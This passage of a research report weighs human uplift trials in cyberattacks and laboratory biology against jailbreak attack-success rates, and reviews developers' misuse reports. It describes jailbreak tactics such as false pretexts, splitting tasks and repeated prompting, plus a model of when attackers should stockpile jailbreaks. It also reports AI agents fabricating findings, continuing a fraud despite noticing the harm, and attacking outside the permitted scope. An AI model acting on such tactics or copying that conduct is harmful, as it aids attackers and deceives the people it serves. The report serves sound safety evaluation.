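Some safeguards did take effect. When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology exercise to four models without a human participant, two of the models refused most or all of the prompts. But participants could switch to another model after a refusal. If each of four models independently refused 80% of the time, for an ASR of 20%, someone who tried all four would get an answer from at least one of them 59% of the time.

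### Trials on computer networks

For computer attacks, researchers can check whether a participant gained access to the target system. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

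Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show whether AI helped. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI, detecting an 18-point rise would take about 100 novices per arm, and this trial had fewer than 80 people per arm at all skill levels. Novices gained most on the early questions, and Aguirre and colleagues take this to suggest that AI mainly helped them get started.

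Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so refusals repeatedly delayed about one in five participants with access. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that safeguards made participants less efficient, but they don't estimate how many more would have succeeded without the safeguards.

The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Participants who used chatbots from the previous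 year had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people working with such an agent. The researchers formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

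| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for security findings | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attempted attacks outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

AI raised the share of people who reached the internal network from 15% to 65%. The 95% margin of error on that 50-point difference, calculated without accounting for the pairing, is about ±26 points, so the uplift was clearly large. The agent scored above the average assisted person but never got into the internal network, so a test that measured only the score would not have shown what people added. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

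Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it allowed authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. They also used a newer model than RAND's trial did, an agent instead of chatbots, and experienced participants, so safeguards may not explain why RAND's trial found so much less uplift. Neither network had defenders trying to stop the attack, so both trials could overstate how often people would succeed against a protected company.

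### The missing jailbroken arm

None of these trials compared people using a jailbroken model with people using the same model as released. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, including their own, and none had a jailbroken arm. The closest is a 2024 Anthropic trial that included both the ordinary Claude 3 and a helpful-only version. It found no significant uplift, but with ten experts in each of its three groups, it could easily have missed a large effect.

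A trial that tested the value of a jailbreak would need four arms. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Arm | Success on the stand-in task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% |
| Model with safeguards | 7% |
| Same model, with a jailbreak supplied | 15% |
| Helpful-only version | 20% |

Here the safeguards remove 13 of the 15 points of uplift, and the jailbreak restores 8 of those 13. Repeating the trial with other jailbreaks would show whether those with higher ASRs restore more uplift. If participants had to find their own jailbreaks, the result would also reflect the effort of finding one, which red-teamers measure. But reliably distinguishing 15% from 20% takes about 900 people per arm, and each jailbreak would add only one data point to the comparison between ASR and restored uplift.

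### The case for routine trials

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should measure harmful uplift as routinely as they run benchmarks, because a model's output doesn't show what a person can do with it. They want system cards to report results for people alone, the model alone, and both together, and they want regulators to set levels of uplift that would trigger a review.

One objection to human trials is their cost. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that expert grading is expensive and hard to scale, and suggest that AI could give the first scores for people to check. Vaccaro and colleagues propose larger trials, with a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect instead of the usual 80%, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% with 95%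 probability takes about 80 people per arm, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 4,900. Routine trials are therefore affordable for tasks that unaided people sometimes complete, but much less so for the rare successes that matter most in catastrophic attacks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise strict corrections for multiple comparisons (Amazon used one), which can hide real risks. They recommend that researchers also report uncorrected results, and call a model safe only if the data rule out an effect above a limit set in advance.

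The ethical objection is that a realistic trial could teach participants to do harm, while a harmless one may not predict harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using safe tasks and first checking how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient standard. That is far below the 0.69 that Buyse and colleagues found too low in the eye disease trial, and a task that met the standard could leave most of the variation in uplift unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues also want government institutes to review trial plans privately, so that researchers can commit to a method in advance without publishing sensitive details.

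Speed may be the hardest problem. RAND published its human trial in May 2026, by which time agents could already solve every challenge in it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that developers can't run a large trial for every new version. They propose using existing trials to fit an equation of the form

predicted uplift = β₁ × (benchmark score 1) + β₂ × (benchmark score 2) + …

where each β describes how much uplift changes with that benchmark. Developers would then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

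This is a proposal to validate a surrogate, and ASR could be one of the benchmarks. But Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public evaluations has only nine entries, on different tasks, and four give no figure for uplift. Trials of helpful-only models also can't show whether ASR belongs in the equation, because those models have no safeguards to bypass.

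## A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves standard molecular biology techniques over 39 four-hour sessions. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants had to produce something that worked, unlike those in the trials of written plans.

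### Eight weeks without a protocol

No participant had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and 81% were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included unnecessary items. Both arms received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

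The trial had five tasks, each a standard laboratory skill. Three formed a core sequence that modelled part of the work of making a virus but used only low-risk materials. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each sample came from.

Participants in the internet arm could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked all known AI tools for this arm, including AI search summaries. In the AI arm, the models ran without safety classifiers.

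### The results

Four people in the AI arm completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
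|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7% | 10% |

AI came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing). In the AI arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the control arm (P = 0.059), and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks, so P-values this close to 0.05 are weak evidence.

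The AI arm also got further on tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate at every step except the final step of DNA assembly. The 22 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

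Finally, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right. This interval's upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. The researchers chose this analysis afterwards because so few people had completed the tasks.

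Hong and colleagues take the upper end as evidence that the average uplift per task is modest, but the uplift for a whole project could exceed it. If AI raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three almost threefold.

### Why this is not proof of no effect

Active Site warns that, with only nine completions, one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more completions in the AI arm would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above the other arm's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better.

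If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 300 people per arm.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their pilot work suggested that more than half of the internet arm would manage DNA assembly, but only 18% did.

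Other people were too optimistic as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results in advance. These are the median forecasts for completing the core sequence:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
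| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 15-point gap between the overall medians is well outside the confidence interval, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against an effect as large as most forecasters expected, though not against a smaller one. The superforecasters' gap of 8 points is only just outside the interval.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7%, roughly twice the original estimate, if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. In effect, they treated the trial itself as a surrogate endpoint, but no data exist to check whether a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with that increase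 in risk.

### The gap between written and physical tasks

Models of the same generation had helped novices a great deal on written and computer-based biology tasks, where Zhang and colleagues reported 4.16-fold gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares that figure with the Active Site result and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

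The contrast is probably real, but comparing the two headline numbers exaggerates it. Active Site's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Measured the same way, the 4.16-fold gain is about 3.5-fold, and its confidence interval overlaps with Active Site's, since it starts at about 2.4 and Active Site's ends at 2.62. The outcomes also differ, since one trial scored answers to questions and the other scored work that took days or weeks.

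One explanation is tacit skill, know-how that people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show manual technique. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit skill. More than half of the internet arm also succeeded at cell culture, so the skill was easier to learn without a teacher than the researchers had assumed.

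Participants may also have been poor at questioning the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The quality of the questions could have mattered more than the quantity, or people who were stuck could have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

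The third explanation concerns the benchmarks that had raised expectations. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

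Benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may also leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are only theorised to matter for real-world risk.

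Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' advice often wasn't good, although all three explanations assume that it mostly was. They re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks for DNA assembly. The first step in that task, choosing the right materials and method, needs only a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI arm with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones.

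| AI arm, DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among the 29 who started correctly, 41% succeeded, about twice the rate among the 56. If all 60 who requested materials had started correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who started correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests the models' mistakes could have hidden a substantial uplift in this task.

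If wrong advice was the main obstacle for novices, a more accurate model would give more uplift at the same attack success rate (ASR). Novices could also get more uplift from the same model by asking better questions. If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit skill, most novices would be unable to finish even with a perfect answer to every question.

The gap may not be confined to novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. But a model can be useful in the laboratory when it doesn't have to teach a beginner. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, for example, had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory protocol over several rounds of real experiments.

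### A perfect bypass that cost nothing

Participants in the AI arm could probably get an answer to almost any question, because the classifiers were off and the tasks were harmless. Their position was close to that of an attacker with a universal jailbreak that took no time to find and did not make the answers worse. Such a jailbreak would have an ASR of nearly 100%, yet AI access did not measurably improve the main outcome.

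Some of the models may still have had trained refusals, so participants' access was not quite equivalent to having a helpful-only model. Hong and colleagues mention only that the classifiers were off, and Parry and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Any remaining refusals can't have mattered much for standard techniques that thousands of students learn every year.

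The result can be turned into a rough upper limit on what a jailbreak would be worth:

value of a bypass = success with the jailbroken model − success with the safeguarded model

Suppose that a jailbreak can't make a model more helpful than removing its safeguards would, and that people with the safeguarded model do at least as well as people with only the internet. Then a jailbreak can't add more than the unguarded model's uplift over the internet alone. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for that uplift is about 7 percentage points. But 7 points would mean 70 additional successes among 1,000 novices, so the limit isn't very reassuring for a task with catastrophic consequences.

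The result also applies only to these tasks, these people and the models of mid-2025. The tasks were harmless, so a model with all its safeguards on might have answered most of the same questions. If so, turning the classifiers off changed little, and the trial measured the benefit of having a model rather than the benefit of bypassing its safeguards. Standard techniques also have plenty of good tutorials, which made the internet arm a strong baseline. Where public information is scarcer, a model that doesn't refuse could help more.

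Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would have to do both, and these steps could reduce the final uplift by stopping people regardless of what a model told them. But they also involve planning and reading, where models have helped novices most, so leaving them out could equally have hidden some uplift. The researchers also simplified some of the laboratory work, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

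The average novice may not be representative of likely attackers. If success at each core task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the internet arm would have completed all three, not 6.6%. Even allowing for the rule that people had to pass cell culture before starting virus production, the figure would be about 2%. A few capable or persistent people evidently did well at several tasks. Attackers who choose a difficult project might be more like these people than like the average novice, and could work for longer than eight weeks. People with training might gain more from a model because they can spot a bad answer, or less because they already know most of the information it would provide. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

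Even with these limits, the trial is good evidence against treating a high ASR as a sign of large uplift on laboratory tasks. It can't show whether a difference in ASR predicts a difference in uplift, because everyone in the AI arm had the same unrestricted access. To test this with harmless tasks, researchers could make a model refuse questions about standard laboratory techniques, as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths, and then compare uplift between arms that use jailbreaks with different ASRs.

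According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of the costs were fixed, and adding another model to such a trial is straightforward. But with completion rates this low, each additional arm would need hundreds of people. Cell culture would be a more practical outcome. Detecting a difference of 55% versus 69% takes about 200 people per arm.

### Newer models

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly reflect older systems. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts, and that they handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Both changes would especially help novices, and the researchers expect that trials with newer models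 could show more uplift.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only a small change if Active Site repeated the trial. They predicted that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the first result and may have overcorrected.

Developers have begun similar work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes laboratory trials that were still at an early stage. The company had finished a written trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a bioweapon, half using its Beam model and half using Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4. Reflection warns that the result isn't statistically significant and that the trial didn't test laboratory skill.

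OpenAI has tested in simulation whether a model could do the laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. Agents have already reduced the skill needed for computer attacks, and they might similarly reduce the tacit skill needed by someone with access to such a facility, but few attackers would have that access.

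Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers rely on between trials. If a trial showed more uplift than the benchmarks had indicated, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. He notes that this works only for releases that can be reversed, which rules out models whose weights are already public.

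## Evidence from recorded misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people who, unlike volunteers in uplift trials, mostly wanted to cause harm. The reports sometimes describe what these people achieved. They have no control group, so they can't measure uplift, but they can show whether a safeguard hindered an attacker and how the attacker responded.

### Five cases

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also divided the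 attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics were a jailbreak, though a simple one, because they got past Claude's training to refuse such work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its plan. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. They used mostly open-source hacking tools, and a well-funded state group could presumably have attacked some of the same targets with more staff. The jailbreak probably let them attack faster and at larger scale without giving them a new kind of attack.

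Criminals have since worked in similar ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The thefts succeeded, so the model's output must have been accurate enough. Anthropic's account of the group mentions no refusals or jailbreaks. This kind of crime existed before AI, but Anthropic believes AI has increased its scale and severity.

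In a fraud case from April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the payment scheme wasn't visible from inside a conversation. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. Accuracy hardly mattered, because the messages only had to be convincing. Without a model, the studio could have paid people to write them, as it already did for about one profile in four. But Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, and human writers would probably have cost far more.

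A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. The fault could have been in the software or the hardware. The members already had relevant expertise and equipment, and Anthropic found that they had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Banning their accounts may therefore have slowed the programme without stopping it.

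OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the closest thing to a recorded counterfactual. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used other AI models, so ChatGPT's refusal may have done little to hinder it.

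### How often a bypass decided the outcome

Three smaller cases involved Claude or ChatGPT. An Iranian developer used Claude to build spyware and fake login pages. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target. Scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, translate messages and keep track of victims. OpenAI says some users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

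| How the attackers dealt with safeguards | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disguised or divided the work | Chinese espionage group, Yemen weapons cell, Iranian developer |
| Kept asking after a refusal | Police academy user |
| No refusals mentioned, or almost none | ShinyHunters affiliates, dating apps, Cambodian scammers |
| Apparently went ahead without the model | Campaign against Japan's prime minister |

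A bypass decides the outcome only if the safeguards could have stopped the attacker and the attacker had no adequate alternative. The first four cases in the table at least partly meet the first condition, but none clearly meets the second. The espionage group had staff and tools, the weapons cell had its own toolkit, and a police analyst can write a report without help. The Iranian developer might have managed with another model, but nobody knows. The eight cases aren't a random sample, so their proportions may not hold for misuse in general.

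A larger data set leaves the same question open. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the accounts by the techniques users wanted help with, not by whether Claude had first refused to help. Each account gets a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

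This score doesn't measure uplift. Because its parts are added together, an account can score highly without a known victim, and Guru and colleagues warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. If the score is roughly right, some unskilled attackers get as much dangerous help from models as skilled ones.

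### Real jailbreaks and benchmark jailbreaks

The pretexts in these cases resemble the role-play and fictional framing in standard jailbreak tests. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a state-linked group used the same approach on Gemini, telling the model to act as a senior security auditor. Google calls this a simple form of attack. None of the eight cases involved encoded requests or text strings found by automated search, although researchers often test both.

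Splitting up a project is harder for a benchmark to capture, because a standard test scores each request separately and would not count a harmless-looking fragment as a harmful request. The Iranian developer got help building working parts of a spyware program, even though Claude's attack success rate (ASR) on the developer's openly malicious requests was about 10%, which would suggest fairly strong protection. A more realistic test would give the tester a whole project and measure how much of it they could finish.

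Attackers also work hard to get and keep access, using stolen accounts, resellers and false identities. In one biology case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. Evidently, organised groups can often get new accounts, so bans may do little to limit their attempts.

The recorded case that most resembles a benchmark involved an unauthorised AI lab trying to copy Claude. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation. An attacker who can test many techniques can use the best one, whereas a benchmark's average ASR also counts the failures. However, the lab wanted training data rather than help with an attack.

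Real attackers use jailbreaks, which in recorded cases tend to be as simple as lying about the purpose of a request, repeating it or splitting the work into parts. Many attackers seem to need no jailbreak. Google finds that the most common malicious uses, research and troubleshooting, resemble ordinary use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it.

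### From answer to harm in cybercrime and biology

In cybercrime, the model can carry out the attack as well as explain it. *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (Security Boulevard, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which a criminal let Claude decide which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. The ShinyHunters affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the model. When the model does this work, two of the links between a bypass and harm matter much less: the attacker's understanding and practical skill.

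This wasn't yet typical in the year that Guru and colleagues studied. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. The accounts that did had risk scores about ten points above the average. By November 2026, Google had concluded that attackers' AI systems were studying software updates and building attacks on the flaws those updates fix, without human involvement. The company's chief threat analyst said the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems much faster and on a much larger scale (Mancini 2026, *Google*).

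Some AI-assisted attacks do use new flaws. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed they had used an AI model other than Gemini to help find and exploit it. The exploit was real, although the program included a made-up severity rating. Google alerted the software's developer, which may have stopped the attack before it began.

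Errors hinder an attacker less when the agent can test its own work. If Claude reports a password that doesn't work, the attacker finds out as soon as they try it. Jailbreaks can lower the quality of an agent's work on long tasks, but an attacker can easily repeat a failed computer attack and try many targets. One French-speaking activist, working alone with AI, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

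The biology cases look very different. Anthropic describes five projects by working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker models. Anthropic judges that their help was mainly clerical. The platform whose operator kept returning after a ban handled research on another virus. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform's developers redirected it to a competitor's more permissive model, so the user could still get help.

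The filters did little to hinder the other three projects. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. They largely allowed the two toxin projects because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to block expert research on new compounds. The filters could therefore reduce the ASR to zero on the requests they target without affecting such projects.

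In all five projects, Claude produced text, analysis or computer-generated designs. The laboratory work still had to be done, and a failed attempt could take weeks. In the Yemen case, the cell could test guidance software in simulation but still had to build and fire a rocket.

A bypass should therefore be a better guide to harm in cybercrime than in biology, as long as the test covers the requests that attackers actually make. The developer also has more chances to intervene when the model does the work itself. Anthropic eventually detected the Chinese espionage group through its sustained activity and could cut off its access. Software or advice that a user already has is harder to take back. When Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the platform kept running because it used local models.

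### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports include only the attackers whom developers catch. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attackers never trigger a refusal and the developer catches 5% of them, or 40 people. The other 200 use jailbreaks, which attract attention, and the developer catches 30%, or 60 people. Jailbreak users would then make up 60% of the detected cases but only 20% of all attackers. Reports could also understate jailbreak use if the people with the best jailbreaks are the hardest to catch. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in a developer's records.

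Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify. A company has reasons to publish cases that make its models look capable or its safety team look effective, and it may have reasons to leave out embarrassing ones, although Anthropic describes several failures of its own safeguards.

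There is often little evidence about the results of misuse. For the Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. In a separate influence operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. A count of successful requests would not have shown this difference, which OpenAI attributes mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

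Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. That is close to the definition used in trials, but investigators see only what happened with the model and have to guess what the same attacker would have done without it.

### The absence of catastrophe and the case for waiting

None of the attacks described above caused mass casualties. This is weak evidence that models can't help someone carry out an attack that does. If mass-casualty attacks happened on average once every ten years, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in two years. Two years without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 1.5 a year. The most capable models have also been available for much less than two years, and a biological project could take longer than that. Safeguards may have prevented some attacks,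 but the record would look the same if hardly anyone had tried.

Attackers might also be saving their strong jailbreaks for more capable models, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for developers to discover and block, so an attacker who uses one today may not have it when a better model arrives. If attackers are waiting, developers are testing their safeguards against weaker attacks than they will eventually face.

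The essay makes this precise with a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working, and let τ be the time in which model capability doubles. Using the jailbreak now is worth 1 unit, and each doubling of capability adds another unit. If the attacker waits Δ months,

expected value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

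Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative

The essay takes τ as 4.3 months, from METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling. The attacker should then wait if the half-life is longer than about three months:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
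| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The conclusion depends on how a jailbroken model's value grows with its capability. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of rising by one unit, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always do better by waiting longer. If value levelled off because current models were already good enough for the crime, the attacker would have little reason to wait. The value of a jailbroken closed model also depends on what open-weight models can do by the time the attacker uses it.

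Impatience also greatly shortens the best delay before using a jailbreak. Suppose a criminal needs money soon and values a gain six months away at half the same gain today. A jailbreak with a 12-month half-life then loses value as if its half-life were 4 months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about six weeks. Governments and well-funded groups could wait longer, and according to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some are already stockpiling jailbreaks, though it doesn't identify any. The essay's model also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, whereas an attacker might use it sparingly now and keep it for later.

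The recorded cases can't establish whether attackers are holding back their best jailbreaks, because an attacker who is waiting leaves nothing to detect. They show that many attackers found current models worth using and that some wanted better ones. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of copying. Those models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers out, or attackers may have escaped notice. If some attackers were holding back their best jailbreaks, a low ASR for known methods would overstate how well those models are protected.
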